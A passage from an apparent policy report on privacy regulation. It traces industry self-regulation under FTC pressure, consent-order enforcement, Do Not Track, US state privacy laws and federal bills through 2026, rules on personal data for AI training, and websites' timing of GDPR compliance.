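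The FTC dropped the request after Timothy Muris became chairman in 2001. In a speech that October, *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) argued that it was too soon to write a workable law. A 1999 statute had just required banks to send customers privacy notices, which produced a large volume of paper that few people understood. A law limited to the internet would treat a web shop more strictly than a mail-order catalogue, and the FTC's own expert committee had failed to agree on what access should mean. "We need more law enforcement, not more laws," Muris said, and promised 50 percent more resources for privacy. According to Government Technology (2001), the push for dozens of privacy bills in Congress had begun to weaken even before the attacks of 11 September.

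### The Network Advertising Initiative

The advertising industry's response to this threat is a good test of the threat models because its membership lists survive. Advertising networks place ads on many unrelated websites. They use cookies, small files that a site saves in a visitor's browser, to recognise the same browser across sites and build a profile of its user's interests. In November 1999, leading networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop on this profiling.

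The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) published its principles in July 2000. Members promised to make websites tell visitors about profiling and to let people opt out of it. They also promised not to use sensitive medical or financial data that identified a person. In *Online Profiling* (2000), the FTC praised the principles and estimated that members accounted for more than 90 percent of network advertising by revenue and ads served. It still asked for a law to cover the remaining companies, new entrants and members that dropped out.

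Swindle dissented again, fearing that the request itself would give companies a reason to stop regulating themselves. In models where companies regulate themselves to forestall a law, this can happen when the law looks so likely that restraint no longer seems worthwhile. In practice, companies abandoned self-regulation after the threat of a law had receded.

*The National Advertising Initiative* (2007), by the World Privacy Forum, a consumer research group, reconstructs the early membership from archived copies of the NAI's website. The later figures come from the NAI's own press releases and reports.

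| Date | Full members | Associate members | Threat of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 | FTC workshop on profiling |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 | FTC has asked Congress for a law |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 | FTC has just dropped the request |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 | low |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 | low |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 | new FTC workshop approaching |
| December 2009 | 35 | 0 | FTC has proposed its own principles |
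| February 2013 | nearly 100 | 0 | Do Not Track talks under way |
| 2017 | 108 | 0 | low |

The dot-com crash explains part of the fall from twelve members to two, so the fall is weaker evidence for the models than it appears. Five of the twelve members listed in November 2000 belonged to one internet company, CMGI, and a sixth was a division of another member, DoubleClick. Several networks merged or failed in 2001 and would have left the list whatever Congress did.

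L90 and 24/7 Media are better evidence. Both were full members in November 2001. A year later, both were still in business but had become associate members, a new category exempt from the principles. The models predict this outcome when a promise is easy to undo and the threat behind it fades.

Enforcement also weakened. The NAI gave the task to TRUSTe, a private certification company that was an associate member of the NAI in 2005. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints, all about opt-outs, but it later published less and less detail, and it stopped separate reports on the NAI in 2006. The World Privacy Forum found no published audits. It also found that the principles had fallen behind the technology. The opt-out was itself a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies lost it, and it had no effect on newer tracking files such as those of Adobe's Flash player. The NAI's director, Trevor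 Hughes, replied in ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* (2007) that the NAI had designed the tool for one kind of advertising, not for every existing practice.

The revival of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) fits the models less well. The NAI rewrote its principles in 2008, partly in response to new FTC proposals, according to ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*, and Google was about to join. But full membership had already recovered from two to eight by 2006, when no law was in prospect. Membership was also higher in 2017 than in 2013, although the threat had faded again, as the NAI's *Annual Compliance Report* (2016) and its 2013 press release show. The market for targeted advertising had grown much larger, and membership may have become useful for reassuring business partners. The NAI also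 began publishing yearly compliance reviews and released the first under its new code in 2009.

Other voluntary programmes from the same years disappeared. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a review for the World Privacy Forum, covers the main ones. A group of companies that sold personal records formed in 1997 and closed in 2001. The Online Privacy Alliance, founded in 1998, showed no substantive activity after 2001. The Better Business Bureaus ran the most demanding scheme, which included independent checks and a complaints procedure. It had licensed only 244 companies by 2000 and stopped taking applicants in 2007.

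Gellman and Dixon compared these programmes to a Potemkin village, put up quickly and left to collapse once regulators looked away. They are committed critics who counted a programme's disappearance as a failure in itself, but the timing they document is hard to explain if companies had valued the programmes for their own sake.

### How settlements became rules

The FTC enforced privacy through individual cases partly because writing general rules had become so hard. In 1975, Congress gave it a general power to make consumer protection rules. In 1980, after a confrontation over how the FTC was using that power, Congress added so many procedural steps that the FTC stopped using it, as Szoka (2014) recounted.

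What remained was Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A privacy case under Section 5 usually goes through these steps:

1. FTC staff ask a company for documents, usually by letter. If they need more, the FTC issues a civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce. Companies rarely contest it, probably because doing so makes a private investigation public, according to Scully and Keegan (2017), in *IAPP Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement*.
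2. Staff draft a complaint that describes the conduct and explains why it broke the law. The company normally agrees to a consent order.
3. The commissioners vote on the settlement, invite public comment and then make the order final.
4. The company carries out the order, often for twenty years. Solove and Hartzog found twenty-year duties in 86 of the 154 privacy orders they analysed. Many required a privacy or security programme and regular assessments by an independent professional.
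5. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which it generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5.

An order binds only the company that signs it, but other companies used the published complaints and orders to learn what the FTC would punish. One leading privacy lawyer told Solove and Hartzog that he read every new order immediately. Solove and Hartzog compared how closely lawyers followed the FTC to how investors study statements by the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They argued that the settlements had come to function like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case.

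The FTC's earliest cases concerned deception. GeoCities, a web-hosting service, accepted an order in 1999 over claims that it had misled users about why it collected their data. In 2004 the FTC went further and treated a retroactive policy change as unfair. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. After this case, a company could no longer avoid a promise about data it already held by rewriting its policy. The FTC also brought cases over inadequate security and over default settings that exposed people's data.

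Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), looked for the effects inside companies by interviewing a small group of chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field. Most of these officers considered compliance with specific statutes a minimum and said their real task was to meet customers' expectations. They gave several reasons. The FTC's standard was open-ended and kept developing, so a company couldn't protect itself by following a fixed checklist. State laws, beginning with California's in 2003, required companies to tell customers about data breaches, which made bad security expensive and embarrassing. Privacy officers had also formed a profession that shared advice and gave its members more influence with senior managers.

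These interviews help explain why some companies did more than the statutes required, but the interviewees were recognised leaders describing their own work. People at companies that had no privacy officer, or whose business was built on selling data, might have given a different account.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Judges rarely ruled on how far Section 5 reached because nearly every company the FTC accused settled. The hotel group Wyndham refused to settle, and the FTC sued it in 2012 over three breaches in 2008 and 2009 in which hackers obtained the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that Congress had never given the FTC power over cybersecurity and that the FTC had never said what security the law required.

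In August 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It held that weak security could be an unfair practice and that the statute itself gave Wyndham fair notice, especially after the second and third break-ins. But its reasoning fit poorly with the idea of a common law of settlements. The court agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were little help in working out what the statute required, since the companies had admitted no liability. It gave more weight to the FTC's complaints and published guide for businesses. Wyndham settled in December 2015 and accepted a twenty-year order, but paid no fine.

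LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, fought the FTC for longer. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013, and in 2016 it ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme. In June 2018 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the lax security was unfair, but they objected that the order told LabMD to meet a general standard of reasonableness without naming anything it had to do or stop doing.

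Many of the FTC's consent orders contained similar wording, and the FTC began to write more specific ones. The ruling did not undo existing settlements, since companies that sign them give up the right to appeal. But it created more technical work for the FTC on every case, because the agency now had to spell out each safeguard. LabMD won the case, though it had already stopped operating in 2014.

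### Do Not Track

In October 2007, ten privacy and consumer groups proposed a way to refuse online tracking altogether, similar to the national list that stops telemarketing calls (World Privacy Forum, *Public Comments*, 2007). Advertisers would give the FTC the addresses of the servers they used for tracking, and browsers could then block those servers.

By December 2010, when FTC staff endorsed the idea in a report, researchers had devised a simpler method. A browser with the setting turned on adds a short line to every request it sends to a website. The value 1 means the user doesn't want tracking, 0 means the user accepts it, and no line means the user has expressed no preference. Unlike the NAI's opt-out cookie, this signal reaches every company at once and remains when the user clears the browser's cookies. But it doesn't block tracking, and it works only if the company that receives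 it chooses to comply.

In a passage that Gellman and Dixon quoted, FTC staff wrote that either legislation or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could establish Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user. Members of Congress introduced bills, but none became law. Browser makers moved quickly, and Mozilla added the setting to Firefox in early 2011. That year the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, convened a working group of companies, academics and privacy advocates to decide what websites should do when they received the signal.

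The group could not agree on what tracking was. Privacy advocates wanted companies that received the signal to stop collecting data about people across different sites. Advertisers wanted to stop only targeted ads and to keep collecting data for other purposes, such as market research, fraud prevention and limiting how often a person sees the same ad. Members also disagreed about how thoroughly a company had to remove identifying details from its data before it could keep them. The group also had to consider whether to exempt sites that the user had chosen to visit, which would favour companies like Google and Facebook, which people visit directly, over advertising networks.

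In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event to honour the Do Not Track signal. That May, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would turn it on by default. Advertisers objected that a default signal expressed Microsoft's preference rather than the user's, and the alliance told its members that they could ignore it. Honouring the signal would have affected advertisers little if few people turned it on, but a default in a major browser could have cut off a large share of their data.

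The Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track working group in September 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. The W3C published a technical specification but closed the group in January 2019 because too few websites had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari a few weeks later, noting that trackers could use the signal to help tell one browser from another.

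Companies had promised to obey the Do Not Track signal before anyone had defined it, and no regulator could make a company accept it. Once a law looked unlikely, advertisers had little to lose by leaving the talks about the signal. Browser makers achieved more when they no longer needed advertisers' cooperation, as when Safari began restricting tracking cookies itself in 2017.

### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

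At the White House event in February 2012, the Obama administration also launched its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a list of seven principles that included individual control over data, transparency and security. The list extended the principles the FTC had used in 1998. One addition was respect for context, meaning that companies should use data in ways consistent with the setting in which people provided it.

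The administration asked Congress to put the list into law. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would invite companies and consumer groups to write voluntary codes of conduct for particular industries. A company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it would risk a deception case under existing law, so this approach didn't depend on Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee asked whether this kind of approach was enough in a hearing that June, *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2012).

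The codes achieved little. The first, on short privacy notices for mobile apps, appeared in 2013, and few apps adopted it. Consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition in June 2015 because companies would not agree that they needed people's consent before identifying them in public.

The administration published a draft bill in February 2015, three years after it published the principles. The bill would have protected companies from enforcement if they followed FTC-approved codes. It would also have overridden many state privacy laws and given individuals no right to sue. Consumer groups thought it was weaker than those laws, while technology companies objected to its costs. Neither side had much reason to prefer the bill to the status quo, and Congress never voted on it.

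In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission moved broadband to a more strictly regulated legal category, which gave it jurisdiction over internet providers' privacy practices. It issued binding privacy rules in 2016, but Congress repealed them in 2017. The FTC regained jurisdiction over those practices in June 2018, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### Did the settlements amount to a law?

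Solove and Hartzog called the FTC's privacy decisions the broadest and most influential regulating force on information privacy in the country. Tushnet (2016), in *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy*, reported that Hoofnagle, who wrote a history of the FTC's privacy work, took a similar view of its settlements. The settlements applied to far more companies than any privacy statute, lasted for decades and grew more specific over time.

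Critics doubted that the FTC's settlements were law. In *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that some fifty data security settlements did not add up to a common law because the FTC's process is too different from a trial. In a common law system, both sides argue their case, a judge gives reasons, and the losing party can appeal. A settlement shows what a company would accept to end an investigation. *Wyndham* supports the critics on this point, and *LabMD* shows what a court may do to an FTC order when a company contests it.

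Enforcement figures also support the critics. GAO counted 101 FTC actions on internet privacy in a decade, most of which involved no civil penalty because the FTC lacked the authority to impose one. The FTC's privacy division had about 45 staff in 2013. In the Gateway Learning case, the company gave up $4,608. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then a record, for violating an earlier order. Its yearly revenue at the time was $37.9 billion.

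Solove and Hartzog replied that fines were not the main deterrent, because companies feared twenty years of audits and a second offence could cost far more than the first. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that included breaking its 2012 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019). The case shows that an order can eventually be enforced, but also that it can fail to prevent the conduct it forbids. Two commissioners thought the FTC's 2020 settlement with the video-call company Zoom was too weak. Solove and Hartzog still defended settlements but accepted some of the dissenters' proposals, PogoWasRight reported.

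Enforcement of existing law was therefore the strongest force in this case, but it mainly affected what companies said. Privacy policies went from rare to nearly universal, and a company that broke its own policy faced a small but real risk of a long-lasting order. The FTC had asked Congress to require choice, access and security as well as notice. The unfairness cases gave security some protection, but consumers gained no general right to choice or access. In 2000, when 97 percent of busy websites collected personal information, the FTC had no general power to stop a company from collecting data that the company openly said it would collect. Policy drift prevailed on collection, because the FTC still lacked that power in 2017 although far more of people's lives had moved online by then.

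## State privacy laws and failed federal bills, 2018–2026

In 2018 California began to write the general privacy rules that the FTC had asked Congress for in 2000. Citizens there can put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent more than $3 million on a privacy measure for the November ballot, and the campaign collected over 600,000 signatures, far more than it needed. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing the measure.

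Mactaggart offered to withdraw his ballot measure if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the last day he could do so. Legislators wrote the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week and passed it without a dissenting vote, and the governor signed it on the final day. Companies disliked the act but had reason to prefer it to the ballot measure, which would have let individuals sue over most violations and required a 70 percent majority in the legislature for later changes. The act limited private suits to certain data breaches and let a simple majority amend it.

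The deal resembled the bargain in Maxwell and colleagues' model of pollution control, except that the concession in California was a statute. The threat of a ballot measure was unusually credible because the measure had a finished text and a fixed date, and no committee chair could block it.

Since January 2020 the act has given Californians the right to see and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them, and to tell those businesses to stop selling it. When companies lobbied to narrow the act, Mactaggart proposed another ballot measure, Proposition 24. In November 2020, 56 percent of voters approved it. The measure created a separate privacy agency and barred amendments that conflict with the law's purpose.

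### How other states followed

Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, traced most other states' privacy laws to the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed, rather than to California's law. Under this template, consumers can see, correct, delete and copy their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated decisions. Companies need consent to use sensitive data, such as health or religious information. Only the state attorney general can sue for violations.

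Virginia was the first to adopt the template, in 2021. Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. Colorado followed the same year, Utah and Connecticut in 2022, and seven more states in each of the next two years. With California, that made 19 states by the end of 2024, or 20 if Florida's narrower law is included.

State privacy laws stopped spreading in 2025, when legislators in at least 13 states proposed laws and none passed, according to Foley's *The Proliferation Everyone Expected Didn’t Happen* (2026). In Washington State, retailers and other businesses fought a bill that included a private right of action. Bills in Georgia and Oklahoma passed one chamber and then failed, partly because consumer groups thought them too weak. Legislators were also busy with AI and children's safety. Foley suggested that some states saw less need for a law because many companies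 already applied the strictest states' rules everywhere.

That last explanation is doubtful, since companies were already doing this in 2024, when seven states passed laws. States also began passing laws again in 2026. Oklahoma's governor signed one on 20 March after seven years of attempts, and Alabama's followed on 16 April, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* (2026). Laws in Louisiana and Vermont brought the total to 23, or 24 with Florida's. Three of the four new laws take effect during 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028, so 19 of the 23 are in force in December 2026.

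Vermont passed its law only after giving up private suits. Governor Phil Scott had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, mainly because it allowed them. The 2026 law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but the legislature attached a statement that it will consider private suits if the attorney general's office does not get enough money to do the job, as FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group.)

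### A common model that started weak

The state laws converged on one structure, at first in a weak form. Most states limit collection to what is relevant to the purposes a company discloses in its privacy policy. A recipe app could collect users' contact lists if its policy gave a purpose for which contacts were relevant. Maryland ties collection more closely to the service the customer asked for, which would probably rule this out.

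The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and the consumer group US PIRG graded 19 state privacy laws. Eight got an F and none got an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). EPIC wants privacy laws to allow private lawsuits and strictly limit data collection, so the grades reflect how closely each law matches the law EPIC prefers.

States have since tightened many of these laws. In 2026 Virginia banned the sale of precise location data and Kentucky widened its definition of sensitive data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026). From January 2027 Delaware's law will cover companies that handle data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026).

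Whether companies obey a browser's opt-out signal depends heavily on legal force. Twelve states require companies to obey a signal that refuses the sale of data or targeted advertising. It is technically similar to Do Not Track, an earlier signal that advertisers abandoned once they faced no penalty for ignoring it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid California $1.2 million in a case that partly concerned its failure to honour the newer signal.

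Enforcement depends on the attorney general's budget and interest. Texas has a fairly weak law but has become one of the country's leading privacy enforcers, according to *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (Null, 2026). But its largest recoveries, about $1.4 billion each from Meta in 2024 and Google in 2025, came under older statutes on biometric data and deceptive trade, not its 2023 privacy act.

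### Three federal bills

While states passed their own privacy laws, members of Congress produced three major bills: the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) and the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413).

| | ADPPA, 2022 | APRA, 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on collection | what a product or service needs, plus a list of permitted uses | the same approach | what is relevant to purposes the company discloses |
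| Discrimination through data | new civil rights protection | new protection, later removed | repeats existing federal bans |
| State privacy laws | displaced, with exceptions | displaced broadly | displaced if they relate to the act |
| Private suits | allowed, with limits | allowed, with limits | none |
| Furthest point reached | full House committee, 53–2 | House subcommittee | House subcommittee hearing |

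The ADPPA came close to the compromise that Kerry, a Brookings Institution fellow, had called for in 2020, which would preempt state laws in exchange for strong protections and some right to sue. Individuals could have sued only from two years after the law took effect, and they would first have had to notify regulators. The bill also would have left a few state laws in place, including the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, under which Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action over facial recognition.

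The ADPPA had support from both parties, including three of the four senior members of the responsible House and Senate committees. The fourth, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, did not back it. The House committee approved the bill on 20 July 2022, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, refused to schedule a floor vote because California's leaders did not want a federal law to override their state's strong one. Kerry spoke to influential California representatives who would have voted for the bill anyway.

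In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the House committee, unexpectedly introduced the APRA together. It would have overridden strict state laws on biometric and health data, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). A subcommittee approved it in May. McMorris Rodgers removed the civil rights section after some Republicans objected to it, and many Democrats and advocacy groups then withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed private suits, and House Republican leaders indicated they would not take up the bill. The full committee never held the vote it had scheduled for 27 June.

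The SECURE Data Act came from Republicans alone. Their working group received more than 250 written responses and met over 170 organisations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). It then wrote a new bill instead of reviving the earlier ones. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it in April 2026. Besides the usual rights, the bill would create a national register of data brokers, which are companies that sell data about people who aren't their customers. A regulator would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before taking action.

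The bill resembles the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky and Tennessee, according to FPF's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. It does not require companies to obey opt-out signals or to assess the risks of their data practices, although all but three states with comprehensive laws require such assessments. Its preemption clause covers any state rule that "relates to" its provisions. FPF noted that, beyond general privacy statutes, the clause could also preempt laws on biometrics, children and data brokers, but courts would have to decide law by law.

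Supporters answer that the bill only nationalises what states have already chosen. Johnson (2026), in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, notes that most state laws use the same limit on collection and do not let individuals sue. This is accurate, but a state can strengthen its law the following year, as Virginia did. Under the bill, only Congress could strengthen the rules, and it has not passed a general privacy law in more than 25 years of trying.

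At a hearing on 3 June, Democrats attacked the preemption clause and the collection rule. Two Republicans also had doubts about consent. Representative Cliff Bentz admitted that he scrolls quickly past online policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). By the end of August no committee had voted on the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

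In December 2026 the SECURE Data Act is still pending in committee, and it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, who called the bill's preemption "sweeping", is in line to chair the House committee. Democrats may bring back something closer to the ADPPA, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and many more states now have laws to defend than in 2022.

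### Did industry come round to a federal law?

The privacy record mostly fits Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's account of industries that turn to Congress once states act. Microsoft called for a federal privacy law in 2005, but even then it complained of a growing patchwork of state rules. Broader support came after California passed its privacy act in June 2018. That September, the US Chamber of Commerce called for a federal law that would override state ones, and a year later 51 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable letter asking Congress for a national law.

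Trade groups that wanted a federal privacy law did not support every bill. The Chamber opposed the ADPPA in 2022 because it allowed private suits and left some state laws standing. Witnesses from the software industry and the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce spoke in favour of a national standard when discussing the SECURE Data Act, which does neither. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, repeated the call in November after counting the four new state laws (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*). Trade groups have therefore asked for a national law more often as state laws have multiplied, but they have not accepted a stricter one to get it.

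The argument rests largely on cost. In 2019 consultants for California's attorney general estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's act. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that employs Johnson and receives money from technology companies, estimated that fifty separate state laws could cost companies outside each state $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

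Both figures are projections. The California estimate multiplied an assumed cost per company, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, by the number of companies the act might cover. The national estimate was based on every state having a privacy law. A company that has built a system for Virginia's rules can reuse most of it in Kentucky, so complying with each additional law should cost less as long as the laws stay alike. Costs may rise again as states amend the template in different ways.

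### Which companies extended the rights

A company can avoid some of these costs by giving all Americans the rights that one state requires. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main individual rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to customers worldwide, and in 2019 it promised to honour California's core rights throughout the United States.

Facebook, by contrast, told advertisers when the California act took effect that it saw no need to change its tracking of people on other websites, because it did not regard this as a "sale" of data. In July 2020 it introduced a setting that restricted its use of such data, but only for people in California. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services, while Facebook depends on targeted advertising, so the same concession would have cost Facebook far more. The contrast fits the idea that companies extend rights nationally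 when this costs less than running separate systems for each state, though two companies can't establish a general rule.

Foley's observation that many companies follow the strictest state's standard is based on a legal analyst's experience, not a survey. Compliance was also uneven within California. In 2020 Consumer Reports asked volunteers to find the opt-out link on the websites of 214 registered data brokers. At least one of the three testers could not find the link on more than 40 percent of the sites. Residents of states without a privacy law had even less protection, since a company could at any time withdraw a right it had granted voluntarily.

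### The FTC's surveillance rule and children's data

The FTC also tried to fill the gap. In August 2022, three weeks after the House committee approved the ADPPA, it voted 3–2 to begin work on a general rule about commercial surveillance and data security. This meant reviving a slow rulemaking procedure from 1975 that the agency had long avoided. The FTC would have had to ask for comments, show that the harmful practices were widespread, publish a proposal and hold hearings before adopting a rule. Commissioner Christine Wilson, who voted no, feared that opponents of the ADPPA would use the rulemaking as an excuse to derail the bill.

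The FTC published 95 questions and received more than 11,000 comments, but it had not proposed a rule by January 2025, when Lina Khan left as chair. Even a finished rule would have been harder to defend in court after *Loper Bright*. The Republican leadership that followed put more effort into children's privacy.

The FTC's powers over children's data are much clearer. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets the agency write rules and seek fines for a first violation. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022, Amazon $25 million in 2023 over children's voice recordings it kept, and Disney $10 million in 2025. The FTC has also updated its rule for the first time since 2013, and companies have had to comply since 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). The law firm still called the agency's recent enforcement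 "somewhat routine".

Congress has struggled to extend even this protection. In March 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to cover teenagers up to 16 as well as children under 13, but it stalled in the House, which passed its own children's safety package in June.

### Personal data and AI training

The use of personal data to train AI models is the clearest case of drift. Neither the FTC's general statute nor most state laws mention it. State laws generally exclude information that a person has made public, which covers much of what AI developers copy from the open web. Many also exempt internal research to improve a product, as would the SECURE Data Act. Null argued that this exemption would put practically all AI training outside the bill. If the bill passed, courts would have to decide whether the exemption is that broad.

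Older rules cover some uses of personal data to train AI. In 2024 the FTC warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its privacy policy to permit AI training, which extends the reasoning of the Gateway Learning case to a new use. A company that announces the training before it collects the data faces much less legal risk. The FTC went further when it updated its children's privacy rule. It said that a service must get separate parental consent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI.

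LaCasse reports in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* that Vermont's new act requires privacy notices to disclose whether a company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Connecticut adopted a similar requirement in 2025. Vermont will also require data brokers to report whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI.

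These rules cover notice, the easiest of the four principles that the FTC asked Congress to require in 2000. State laws now give people in 19 states rights of access and choice that they did not have in 2017, and companies are legally bound to honor them. In the other states, a company can still generally collect any data it openly says it will collect. Vermont's disclosure rule won't apply until January 2028, and even then it won't require a company to ask permission before training on its customers' data.

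## Preparing early for European rules, 2016–2026

Companies in the EU usually have one text to follow, unlike those that waited for an American privacy law. Once the EU passes a major law, they also know when it will apply, which is normally a year or more after its adoption. Anticipatory compliance should therefore be easiest to find in Europe.

The obvious hypothesis is that companies lobby or wait while a law's text can still change, and prepare once the text and the date it applies are fixed. Four EU laws provide a rough test because they differ in how much lawmakers had settled and when.

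| Law | Proposed | Final text | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | 25 May 2018, never moved |
| ePrivacy Regulation | January 2017 | none | none |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | mid-2024, amended July 2026 | August 2026 and August 2027, moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | none | none |

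### The GDPR and the month before the deadline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, gave companies two years' notice and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. It requires websites to explain in plain language what personal data they collect, why, and what rights visitors have. Researchers can check this from outside a company, so most of the evidence on when companies prepared comes from websites.

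Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites at least once a month from January to October 2018 and found earlier privacy policies in the Internet Archive. More than 60 percent of the sites had not changed their policies in 2016 or 2017, but half updated them in the month before the 25 May 2018 deadline. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after it.

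Other samples show the same rush. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language policies and found that more than 45 percent changed between March and July 2018. Policies on EU websites changed more than those elsewhere. Websites added cookie banners even closer to the deadline. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found banners on 38.9 percent of websites in a scan just before the deadline and on 61.9 percent in a second scan later that month. Among the same 3,674 sites, however, the share with any privacy policy rose steadily from 67.3 percent in January to 90.3 percent in December, with no comparable jump in May.

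These studies record when a company published new text, but the work behind it may have begun much earlier. A firm has to find out what data it holds before it can describe them. In Degeling and colleagues' data, the average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018, then to 3,603 in late May. Part of the early growth may be an artefact, because the older texts came from the archive and the newer ones from the researchers' own scans.

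Companies changed what they collected much less than what they published. The average site in Degeling and colleagues' sample used 3.5 outside tracking services in January 2018, and the number did not change significantly after May. Only 37 sites began to wait for explicit consent before tracking visitors, and 146 stopped using trackers. At the end of May, 931 sites still had no privacy policy.

Much of the technical work came after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, measured how many websites used a consent management platform, an outside service that displays the cookie banner and records visitors' choices. Among 11,819 sites in countries with the GDPR, the share rose from about 5 percent in May 2018 to 30 percent at the start of 2021 and 42 percent in late 2023. Before May 2018, early compliance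 was the main driver of change, but it mostly produced notices.

### Cookie rules without the ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the European Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which covers cookies and the confidentiality of messages. The Commission wanted it to apply from the same day as the GDPR. The member states took until February 2021 to agree on a text, and their negotiations with the European Parliament then broke down, according to Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025). In *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, blames industry and some governments for blocking the regulation.

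The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement and that newer laws had made the proposal outdated. Many accounts date the withdrawal to that announcement, but the Commission approved it on 16 July and published the notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October (*Withdrawal of Commission proposals*).

During those eight years the old directive's rule on cookies became stricter without any change to its wording. Since 2009 the directive has allowed a website to store information on a visitor's device only with consent, unless the storage is necessary for the site to work. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the GDPR's stricter definition has applied to cookies since May 2018. Because the cookie rule changes when that definition changes, drift affected it less than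 it affects rules that fix a number or category.

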